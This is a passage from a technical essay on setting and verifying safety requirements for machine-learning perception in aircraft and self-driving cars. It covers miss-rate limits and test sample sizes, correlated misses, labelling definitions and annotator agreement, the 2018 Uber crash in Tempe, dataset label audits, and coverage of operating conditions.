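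Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely, which Pai's derivation leaves out. It covers only situations in which a sign is present, the camera works normally and nothing nearby resembles a No Entry sign. He acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic until he accounts for false alarms and misclassified signs.

### How many test images this takes

Nobody can observe the true miss rate, so developers estimate it from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over η independent samples is more than ε away from the true value:

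P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ηε²)

If this chance may be at most δ, the number of samples has to satisfy

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001. For ε he takes half the gap between the highest tolerable miss rate and the required one, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. Dividing ln(2/δ) = ln(2,000) ≈ 7.60 by 2ε² = 0.000288 and rounding up gives 26,393 samples.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so the result is pessimistic. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer images. With the same δ and ε, and a miss rate of 0.1, it needs about 6,800. Both figures account only for sampling error, not for errors in the labels.

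The samples must also be independent and come from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Images from the same approach to a sign are not independent. In the worst case, 12 images from one approach count as a single sample, and the developer needs 26,393 separate approaches.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula also assumes that misses are independent, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Under it, a limit a hundred times as strict, the step from "minor" to "major" in aviation, would lower the permissible miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Even a mediocre detector seems safe because seven independent misses among 12 images are so unlikely.

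But the 12 images show the same sign, through the same lens and in the same light, about a tenth of a second apart. If dirt on the sign causes a miss in the first image, it will probably cause one in the second. Pai's network has no memory and always gives the same output for the same image, so nearly identical images will usually produce the same mistake.

Pai does not estimate the effect of this correlation, but it is easy to do. Suppose that each approach to a sign has its own miss rate, low for a clean sign in sunlight and high for a dirty one in fog, with an average of 0.1. If the rate varies between approaches according to a beta distribution, the number of misses in 12 images follows a beta-binomial distribution. Its correlation parameter is 0 if every approach has the same miss rate, and 1 if the network always misses either all 12 images or none. The following figures are recalculated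 on this basis and do not come from Pai's paper.

| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Just inside |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | About 40 times |
| 1 (identical) | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 uses up almost the whole margin between 0.1 and 0.124. With a correlation of 0.1, the network could miss the sign in at most about 0.9 per cent of images, instead of 10 per cent, and still stay within the limit. Pai reports no measured correlation, and the correlation between images taken so close together may well be higher than 0.1.

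Pai acknowledges that the images are a correlated time series and that his model's independence condition "is not met". He says he uses the model only to define the requirements, and that nobody may use it to verify them. Developers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated data, and must include the original limit of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000. A network that misses 10 per cent of images, with the misses clustered in long runs, would pass the per-image test but exceed this limit.

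This reply is enough to defend the safety case, provided that the developer runs the sign-level test on real image sequences. The test is expensive because the developer needs about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

Despite the reply, 0.1 is a poor design target, because the table shows that a network can have a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and still exceed the limit 500 times over. This contradicts Pai's conclusion that his requirements are the tolerable minimum, which he bases on the argument that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. A team that trained its network to 0.1 might find out only in the final tests that it needed 0.01. It would be better to measure the correlation on an early prototype and then derive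 the per-image requirement from it.

### Why average precision is a poor safety requirement

Developers usually report the quality of an object detector as average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and developers choose a cut-off score below which the system ignores detections. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, so it summarises many possible cut-offs, but the finished system uses only one.

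The score also combines misses and false alarms, which can have very different consequences. It gives a parked car in the distance the same weight as a child in front of the bumper. Because it treats every image separately, a network that misses one image in ten at random can have the same score as one that misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign.

In a 2023 study of runway signs, Dmitriev and colleagues report an average precision of 100 per cent for one of two networks on test images from a flight simulator. Their data requirements specify signs at three American airports, 10 to 16 metres from the camera. Under Pai's assumptions, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to stop, even if the pilot reacts instantly. A perfect score at distances up to 16 metres therefore does not show that such an aircraft would stop in time.

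The same study includes a threshold that was not derived from the hazard. A monitor compares the sign positions that the two networks report, and blocks the output if the positions overlap too little. The developers set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a sensible engineering goal, but meeting it doesn't show how often both networks agree on a wrong answer.

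### Requirements based on what people can see

Pai's method needs a probability limit to start from, and it does not specify how dark, blurred or frosty an image may be before a miss becomes excusable. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive that boundary from human ability. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

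They chose eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and brightness, using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. To compare the changes on one scale, they calculated a "visual change" score from an existing measure of how much visual information an image retains. The score is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the content becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. For each type of change, Hu and colleagues found the score at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. This produced two requirements:

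- Up to 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
- Up to 0.91, the network must give the same answer for the frosted image and the original as reliably as it does when the change is tiny.

Developers can check the second requirement without labels, because it compares the network only with itself.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, although several came close to meeting the second. The shortfalls were often small. For example, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent when noise was added. The tests still revealed weaknesses that an ordinary benchmark had not shown. One network ranked first of six for accuracy on noisy images, but second to last for giving consistent answers.

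This kind of requirement is relative, so it cannot replace a limit like Pai's. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original photographs and a third of the brightened or darkened versions. This satisfies the accuracy requirement, although the network is wrong two times out of three.

The time limit may also make the requirements too lenient. Hu and colleagues imposed it to make the comparison between people and networks fair, but a driver can often look for longer than a fifth of a second. Drivers may therefore cope with a wider range of images than the range measured in the experiment. A requirement based on human vision also doesn't cover cases where a heat sensor could find a pedestrian whom no driver would see.

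The numbers apply only to one task and one kind of image. With a set of low-resolution photographs, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. It could then use the human experiment to choose which degraded images belong in the test set, and a calculation like Pai's to set how many of them the network may miss.

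### Driving models without a separate perception output

Pai can set a miss rate because his network outputs detections, and a tester can mark each one as right or wrong. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving. *Argus* (2025), a paper on the safety of such systems, describes the usual output as a series of points for the car to follow and a desired speed, which a conventional controller converts into steering, braking and throttle. The network may never output "pedestrian", so an engineer may have nothing to attach a miss rate to.

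The objection matters because companies are adopting this design. Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Supporters argue that training the whole system together avoids the errors that build up between separately trained parts.

One reply is to train the system end to end but keep a perception output. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned internal signals. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, which the company uses for safety checks during driving, and a separate layer checks every path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns that a pure end-to-end model risks "black box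 failures". Waymo competes with companies that use such models. Neither post gives error rates for the objects or the checks.

With explicit objects, an assessor can again set a limit on missed pedestrians. However, the planning part also receives the internal signals, so a correct list of objects does not prove that the car used it. If the checking layer relies on the same list, it will also miss any pedestrian the list omits, so an assessor would need to know where that layer gets its information.

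Another reply is to set the limit on the driving itself. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, do this for small networks that steer a simulated car at 20 miles an hour using one camera. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car can drift 0.668 metres before it leaves the lane. At speed v, with wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), a constant steering error Δδ that lasts for T seconds moves the car sideways by

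y = v²T²·Δδ / (2L)

Ghalan and colleagues set T at 1.85 seconds, based on when simulated cars began to leave the lane. The largest tolerable steering error is then about 0.84 degrees. Like Pai, they found that errors in single images are a poor guide to how well a network drives. A limit on the worst error in any single image rejected networks that drove well, because an error that soon reverses hardly moves the car.

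They then calculated how far fog, night or low sun could shift the steering. At many positions along the road, they blended a clear image with a degraded one in every proportion and used the network's weights to compute a bound on its steering across all the blends. On a simulated highway, all six informative verdicts agreed with test drives, partly because they had chosen T on the same road, although the verdicts also held for a range of other values of T. On a second road, with T unchanged, four of six verdicts agreed, and in the other two the method rejected a network that had driven safely.

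A weakness of their criterion is that it averages the steering error over the whole lap. An error lasting two seconds can take the car out of its lane but hardly changes an average over several minutes, and errors to the left and right cancel out. This may explain why a network trained only in clear weather left the lane in full-strength fog, although its calculated average error there was only 0.69 of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues point to the figure of 1.01 for a thinner, intermediate fog, but the test drives used the full-strength fog. The study also has no pedestrians or other obstacles, and a limit on steering error would not show whether a car brakes for them.

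Other researchers organise the safety argument around driving tasks. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a simulated driving model that also follows instructions in everyday language. It combines five functions of the system with nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing, and argues that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. One of the five functions, processing the camera's information properly, is a requirement on perception, but the paper gives no figure for how often it may fail. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends hazard analysis to the whole life of an end-to-end system, from gathering data to deployment. This helps to find hazards but does not by itself produce an error limit either.

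Public evidence for end-to-end models still consists mostly of benchmark scores, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges. Like average precision, these scores can hide catastrophic failures. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports an average score of 90.3 on a driving benchmark after cutting such failures, the cases that score zero, by 48 per cent. About half of them therefore remained despite the high average.

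For a model with no perception output, the most direct substitute is a limit on failed encounters, for example the share of encounters with a pedestrian in which the car does not brake in time. This limit accounts for correlated misses because each encounter counts once, however many images it contains. Testing it requires as many separate encounters as Pai's sign-level test needs approaches. Failures are also harder to diagnose, because the result alone does not show whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected them and planned badly. The developers therefore do not know whether to improve the labels, the camera or the planning.

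## Define what must be perceived and label it consistently

A limit on missed pedestrians has no fixed meaning until developers decide who counts as a pedestrian. Czarnecki and Salay take a pedestrian to be a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which leaves open cases such as a child on a kick scooter. This conceptual uncertainty (F1) adds to labelling uncertainty (F5), so developers should address them together.

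### Test the definition on hard cases

Researchers who publish driving datasets have to decide such cases. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) sorts about 35,000 people in street scenes by posture. It classes people who are walking, running or standing as pedestrians, and has separate classes for riders, sitting people and people in unusual postures. The table compares these rules with the definition above.

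| What the camera records | Definition above | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pushing a bicycle across the road | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| A child on a moving kick scooter | Unclear: is a kick scooter a vehicle? | Unclear: the child is standing, but also riding |
| Someone in a wheelchair | Unclear: is a wheelchair a vehicle? | Sitting person |
| Someone lying in the road | Pedestrian | Probably "other person" |
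| Someone standing on the pavement | Depends on whether "road" includes the pavement | Pedestrian |
| A reflection in a window, or a figure on a poster | Not a person | Region to ignore |

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) instead counts people on scooters and in wheelchairs as riders. A developer who merges the two datasets without relabelling them will therefore train a network on contradictory labels.

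These rules also determine what a test score covers. When Zhang and colleagues score a pedestrian detector, they leave out people who don't meet their definition of a pedestrian, about 17 per cent of the people in the dataset, so a network that misses every wheelchair user gets the same score as one that finds them all. That is acceptable for comparing research methods, but not for a safety case. Zhang and colleagues also don't count false alarms caused by posters and reflections, although a car that brakes for a poster may be hit from behind.

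Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in a definition. It sets a practical minimum for the total uncertainty of a measurement, because a better instrument cannot remove it. Perception has the same limit. If careful people who can see the objects clearly still disagree about the class of 3 in 100, a better camera will not make it possible to verify a miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

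A more detailed definition lowers this minimum, and so does a concept that leaves less open to interpretation. To decide whether to brake, a car mainly needs to know whether a person is in or near its path, including a child, a wheelchair user or someone lying down. Predicting where that person will go requires finer distinctions, because a cyclist moves faster than a walker. Developers can therefore use "person" as the class and record posture, means of transport and activity as separate attributes.

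### The woman with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

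The car's system first classified the woman as a vehicle, then as "other", then switched several times between the two. It changed the class to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, to "other" at 1.5 seconds and back to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds. The system used the class to predict her path, assuming that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along that lane and that "other" objects were stationary. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving sideways into the car's path. It did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds.

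The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of how much this reduced the distance left for braking. At about 45 miles an hour, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's own limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. It was still about 48 metres from the point of impact when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, but just over 20 metres away at 1.2 seconds before impact.

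Accounts differ on how the system treated pedestrians away from crossings. The NTSB explains in its detailed description of the software that the system assigned them no explicit goal, but might still predict that they would cross the road if it continuously detected them and classified them as pedestrians. In a later passage, the NTSB states more broadly that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's detailed description of how the system treated people it had classified as pedestrians elsewhere.

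The NTSB named a different probable cause, which was that the human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and Uber's own system was designed to wait one second after recognising an emergency and not to brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable.

The crash still illustrates a conceptual gap well. The system had classes for pedestrians and bicyclists, and a person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like each. An expert reviewing a list of borderline cases might well have noticed this. But correct training labels would not have been enough, because the tracking and prediction rules also have to work for such a person. The record of classifications does not show whether the training labels contributed to the failure.

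### Write the rules and measure agreement

Developers should write down the definition and its attributes, with an example image and a ruling for every borderline case they can think of. The experts who then review it should include people who know the road users concerned, such as wheelchair users, and the engineers who program the car's planning, because those engineers know what the car does differently for each class.

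Many labelling errors start with poor instructions. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identified 18 recurring types of error in a study of six companies and four research institutes. These errors include ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance and labellers who do not know what the data are for.

Next, at least two people label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Suppose that labellers A and B each judge 1,000 objects, with these invented results:

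| | B: pedestrian | B: not a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **A: pedestrian** | 40 | 30 |
| **A: not a pedestrian** | 20 | 910 |

They agree on 950 objects, or 95 per cent. However, most of the objects are obviously not pedestrians, so two people who answered at random in the same proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A chose "pedestrian" for 7 per cent of the objects and B for 6 per cent, so pₑ = 0.07 × 0.06 + 0.93 × 0.94 ≈ 0.878. This gives κ = (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. κ is a fairer summary than the observed agreement of 0.95, since the labellers agreed on only 40 of the 90 objects that at least one of them called a pedestrian.

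Kappa depends on how common each class is, so developers should report the full table with it. If there are more than two labellers or some answers are missing, they can use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Neither coefficient reveals objects that every labeller overlooked or mistakes they all made by following the same bad rule.

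### Find out why the labellers disagree

The 50 disagreements may come from the definition, the image or carelessness, and each cause needs a different remedy. The team can ask both labellers to describe what they see. If both describe a child on a scooter but choose different classes, the cause is the definition. If one sees a child and the other a post, the image is too poor, for instance because it is dark or something blocks the view. If a labeller looks again and immediately corrects the answer, the cause was carelessness.

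Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, built this kind of check into the labelling. They replaced the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones, whether it is a real human and what it is doing, and put each to 11 people. They multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". If 10 of the 11 people answer "human" but only 6 answer "walking, running or standing", the result is about 0.5, and the separate answers show that the doubt concerns the activity.

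With the two questions, the average width of the 95 per cent confidence interval fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while labelling time rose from 38 to 57 seconds per object. But Penquitt and colleagues also collected twice as many answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from splitting the question. They report that the single question led to several hundred wrong labels, but they counted these against a reference built mainly from the two-question method, so the count favours that method.

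Suppose 30 of the 50 disagreements between A and B concern children on kick scooters. The team rules that these children count as pedestrians, adds a picture to the instructions and has A and B relabel the sample. If both follow the rule, they now agree on 70 pedestrians and disagree on 20 objects, 10 in each direction, and kappa rises to about 0.86. The rise shows that the rule is clear, but the rule could still make the car less safe if the planning software treats pedestrians as moving at walking pace.

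### When to keep the disagreement

Even after the team revises the rules and corrects slips, careful labellers will still disagree about some images. Suppose 5 of 11 labellers see a person in a dark shape by the road. A majority vote labels the shape "not a person", so training penalises the network for reporting a person, and the test counts such a report as a false alarm. If the team keeps the distribution, 5/11 or about 0.45, it can train the network to output a similar probability, and the car can slow down in response. Developers should therefore keep the distribution when the doubt comes from the image. If labellers disagree because the definition is unclear, for example about how to class a scooter rider, developers have to make a ruling, because the car needs a rule for how to treat one.

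A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement between labellers, as an example from medicine shows. For the Lung Image Database Consortium's collection of chest scans, which Armato and colleagues described in 2011, four radiologists read each scan, then read it again with the others' anonymous marks in view, but did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, all four did so for only 928, about 35 per cent. A test that used only the unanimous cases would leave out most of the difficult lesions and would probably understate the system's miss rate.

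Distributions contain errors too. A share of one half estimated from 11 answers has a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 0.25 to 0.75. Labellers also tend to accept a class that the labelling software suggests. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared answers given with and without a suggestion in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. For kitchen objects in everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the share choosing that class by almost 17 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced this effect to about 7 points. They found little or no such bias in one of their driving datasets, so each labelling team has to measure it for its own task.

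### What audits of driving datasets have found

The same 2026 study audited two widely used driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, along with two sets of everyday photographs. Labellers searched each image repeatedly for objects, drew boxes around them and then classified them, with at least 11 answers per object. Experts also searched a sample of images from each dataset for unlabelled objects.

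| Finding | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible objects of any size without an original label | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Missing labels, larger and clearer objects only | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed boxes, larger and clearer objects only | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class, larger and clearer objects only | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The last three rows count only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class the labellers largely agreed on. They give the errors as a percentage of the original labels. The 41.5 per cent figure overstates the number of mistakes because it includes objects in areas that KITTI's creators had deliberately marked as "don't care". An assessor should ask how many of the objects that the perception requirement covers are unlabelled. For a fast car, these objects may include distant people who are only a few pixels high.

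The 2025 audit by Penquitt and colleagues covered 1,497 KITTI images with 896 original pedestrian labels. Under strict rules that excluded small figures, doubtful cases and "don't care" areas, they found 206 errors. In 97 of these the pedestrian had no box, and in 109 the box was badly placed. They report this as an error rate of 18 per cent. With no restriction on size or area, and a lower threshold for agreement, the rate was 49 per cent.

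Other reviewers of the same dataset found fewer missing pedestrians. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes reviewers manually correcting 97 KITTI images and adding 430 boxes. Of these, 425 were for cars, so at most five were for pedestrians, whereas the 2025 audit's default rules would suggest about 15 in that many images. The choice of images or the reviewers' standards may explain the difference.

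Labellers also add people who are not there. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found reflections on cars, figures on posters and bus passengers labelled as distant groups of people.

Networks can learn to miss objects that their training labels omit. When Penquitt and colleagues retested detectors with the corrected KITTI labels, the average precision of RT-DETR, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 per cent. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 per cent and overtook it. The best detector on KITTI changed, although they conclude that the ranking of detectors remains largely stable across datasets. They suggest that the trained networks had become biased towards the original labels. If so, overlooking the same objects as the labellers raised the networks' scores on the original test.

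Corrected labels can still contain many errors. In the 2025 study, low-quality relabelling introduced more errors than it removed, and automatic methods for finding label errors missed up to 66 per cent of label errors. The corrected KITTI labels of 2026 still omitted an estimated 11.6 per cent of visible objects.

### How wrong test labels limit a measured miss rate

Suppose a perception requirement allows a network to miss at most 10 per cent of pedestrians. In a large test, it misses 5 per cent of the labelled ones, so it appears to pass easily. But the labellers overlooked a share u of the real pedestrians, and the test contains no information about how the network performs on them. If m is the miss rate on labelled pedestrians and q the rate on unlabelled ones, the true miss rate is

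M = (1 − u)·m + u·q

With u = 0.1 and m = 0.05, M ranges from 4.5 per cent, if the network finds all the unlabelled pedestrians, to 14.5 per cent, if it finds none. M is likely to be towards the upper end, because pedestrians who are hard for a labeller to see are often hard for a network to detect.

The developers can narrow the range with an audit. Suppose several people thoroughly search a random sample of the test images and find 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom had no label. The network misses 55 of those 100 unlabelled pedestrians. The estimated miss rate is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of about 1.3 percentage points for the sampling error in the audit, so the network no longer clearly meets its requirement.

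Labelling things that are not people as pedestrians causes the opposite error. If 2 per cent of the "pedestrians" in the test are figures on posters, a perfect network will not detect them and will score a miss rate of 2 per cent, so the test could not confirm a limit of 0.1 per cent. Developers who examine only the network's apparent misses will find and remove these labels, which improves the score. They will not find the unlabelled pedestrians that the network also missed, so auditors have to search whole images.

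### Specify what can be specified

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, agree with engineers who doubt that a concept like "pedestrian" can be defined completely. People learn such categories partly from examples, which is one reason developers use machine learning for them. But the car safety standard ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification. By their count, which gives more weight to methods the standard strongly recommends, about half of its methods for verifying and testing software are unusable without one.

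*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an "implicit specification" of what the system must detect, and asks developers to check that the data are correct and complete. Salay and Czarnecki consider a training set an inadequate substitute for a specification, because a training set is always incomplete, whereas a specification covers cases that nobody has recorded.

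They propose partial specifications instead. A necessary condition must hold for every pedestrian, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A sufficient condition is enough to classify an object as a pedestrian, such as having two connected legs and arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture. An invariant specifies a change that must not affect the answer, such as adding snow or moving the person to another part of the image. Engineers can use these conditions to train the network, test it and check its output while the car is driving.

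Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their example conditions hold "with high likelihood", and exceptions are easy to find. A shop-window mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition. If the network draws one box around an adult and a child on their shoulders, the box may be taller than 8 feet, and a car that relied on the height rule would not treat either person as a pedestrian. A false necessary condition is therefore particularly dangerous. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that "leg" and "arm" are no easier to define than "pedestrian". They suggest describing the body with a wire-frame model that software can compare with the image, although developers still have to train part of that model on examples.

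The most useful partial specifications avoid the disputed concept. Uber's system in Tempe needed a rule that an object keeps its recorded path when its class changes. An engineer can write and test that rule without deciding whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. Uber changed its software to work this way after the crash.

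## Check that the data cover the situations of use

Developers have to check that the data contain every relevant kind of situation, with enough examples of each for training and testing, because careful labelling does not close a coverage gap (F2). Suppose a test set has three images of wheelchair users at night. Even if the network detects the person in all three, its true miss rate for wheelchair users at night could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

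Czarnecki and Salay propose that labellers also tag features of each scene, so that developers can calculate which situations the data contain and how often. Tags cover only situations that someone has thought of. Czarnecki and Salay write that developers need extensive testing and data collection in the field to discover the others.

### Turn the domain into a table of situations

1. Split the operational design domain into attributes and list the values of each. "Light", for example, could be day, dusk, lit night or unlit night.
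2. Tag every recording with its values.
3. Count the independent recordings that have each value and each combination of values.
4. Compare these counts with how often the same situations occur in use, according to fleet recordings, traffic counts or weather records.
5. Fill the gaps by collecting more data on the road, staging scenes on a test track or simulating them.

The attributes should describe both the objects and their surroundings. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, a 2022 paper on specifying datasets, calls for describing the variation within each class, which for pedestrians would include clothing and posture. Carmakers usually start from driving scenarios when they define the domain. Aviation engineers may instead start from the parameters of the data that a system can receive, as Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023) do in *Data-centric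 Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

Gaps in the data can be hard to fill even when they are easy to find. In the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer explained that mapping camera data to the domain shows what is missing, but the study also gives images of animals as an example of data that are difficult to collect. Carmakers can stage some rare scenes. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW validated a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour without the driver watching the road. The validation included test-track experiments for dangerous situations that seldom appear in recordings from the road.

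Filling gaps changes the proportion of each situation in the dataset, so developers need the frequencies from step 4 to interpret the test results. If a network misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 12 per cent at night, a test set with equal numbers of daytime and night-time pedestrians gives a miss rate of 7 per cent. If only a tenth of the pedestrians the system encounters in use appear at night, the miss rate in use is 3 per cent.

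### Count combinations as well as single values

Suppose the domain has eight attributes (light, weather, road surface, distance, occlusion, clothing, posture and background) with four values each. There are 32 single values and 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations, and few developers could collect enough examples of every full combination. But there are only 448 pairs of values from different attributes, because eight attributes form 28 pairs and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations.

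Every scene contains 28 of these pairs, one for each pair of attributes. A standard design from experimental statistics includes each of the 448 pairs twice in just 32 scenes, 0.05 per cent of all possible combinations. If the network always fails when two particular conditions coincide, such as darkness and a crouching posture, testing it on these scenes will reveal the failure.

A set of 32 scenes that covers every pair of attribute values may not reveal a failure that needs three conditions. Any three attributes have 64 combinations of values, and 32 scenes can include at most half of them. A network that overlooks people only when the street is unlit, it is raining and they are wearing dark clothing could therefore pass a test with full pairwise coverage.

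Two examples of a pair are also too few to measure a miss rate. Repeating the design 15 times, with different people in different places, gives 480 scenes and 30 examples of each pair. If the network detects the pedestrian in all 30, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate for that pair is just under 10 per cent. Data from ordinary driving cover the pairs much less evenly. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and one in ten appears at night, 10,000 recorded pedestrians will include about one wheelchair user at night.

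The usual argument for stopping at pairs is the "sparsity of effects" principle, which Werling and colleagues adopt from experimental statistics. In most systems, a few single factors and simple interactions account for most of the variation in the result. However, they also write that developers can never be certain a pedestrian detector will meet its requirement under a new combination of conditions. A developer who relies on the principle should test a random sample of three-way combinations and check whether the miss rates are close to those predicted from single values and pairs.

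*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that researchers use combinatorial coverage to generate tests for perception. It also describes a variant, k-projection coverage, that uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations. Experts can remove impossible combinations, such as rain in a tunnel, but each removal raises the coverage score, so the safety case should justify each one.

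### A full score on a short list

Developers often summarise such a table in one percentage. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, use

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n · t · c)

Here N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, there are t tags and c categories, and n is the number of examples required for each combination. The minimum prevents a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another.

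They applied this to highD, a public dataset of over 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed on German motorways. Using 18 tags and ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, they extracted more than 200,000 scenarios. The score was 100 per cent for n = 10, and the rarest of the 180 combinations occurred 12 times.

Yet only about 75 per cent of the moments in the recordings belonged to any of the ten categories. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise this figure to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100 per cent.

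A coverage score is therefore only as informative as its list of tags. None of the 18 tags concerns light, weather or pedestrians, so the full score is almost irrelevant to a camera that must detect people. Even a good list describes only what people notice about a scene. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions that people describe from the distribution of the sensor data. Two recordings tagged "night, rain" can have very different pixels, for instance if only one shows headlights reflected in a wet road.

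### Situations that nobody has listed

Ed Olson, head of the automated-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Few developers would have had a tag for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

The car safety standard ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four classes, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers test the known scenarios, and if the system behaves hazardously, they change it or restrict its use. They also search for unknown scenarios, for example by driving in new places. Once they find one, such as a scenario involving a disco ball, it becomes a known scenario that they can test.

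Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest class to deal with. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard requires the likelihood of meeting one to be "sufficiently small" and suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. To quantify that likelihood, a developer has to estimate how often scenarios occur that have never appeared in the data.

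### Estimate how often something new will appear

Statisticians have a simple method for this, the Good–Turing estimate. If n observations include f₁ kinds that occur exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea largely to Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Turing had a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details. The method can be justified by considering the last observation, which was new when it arrived only if its kind occurs exactly once in the whole set. If the observations are independent and come from the same conditions, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is the share of observations whose kind occurs once. For a large set, the chance that the next observation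 will be new is almost the same.

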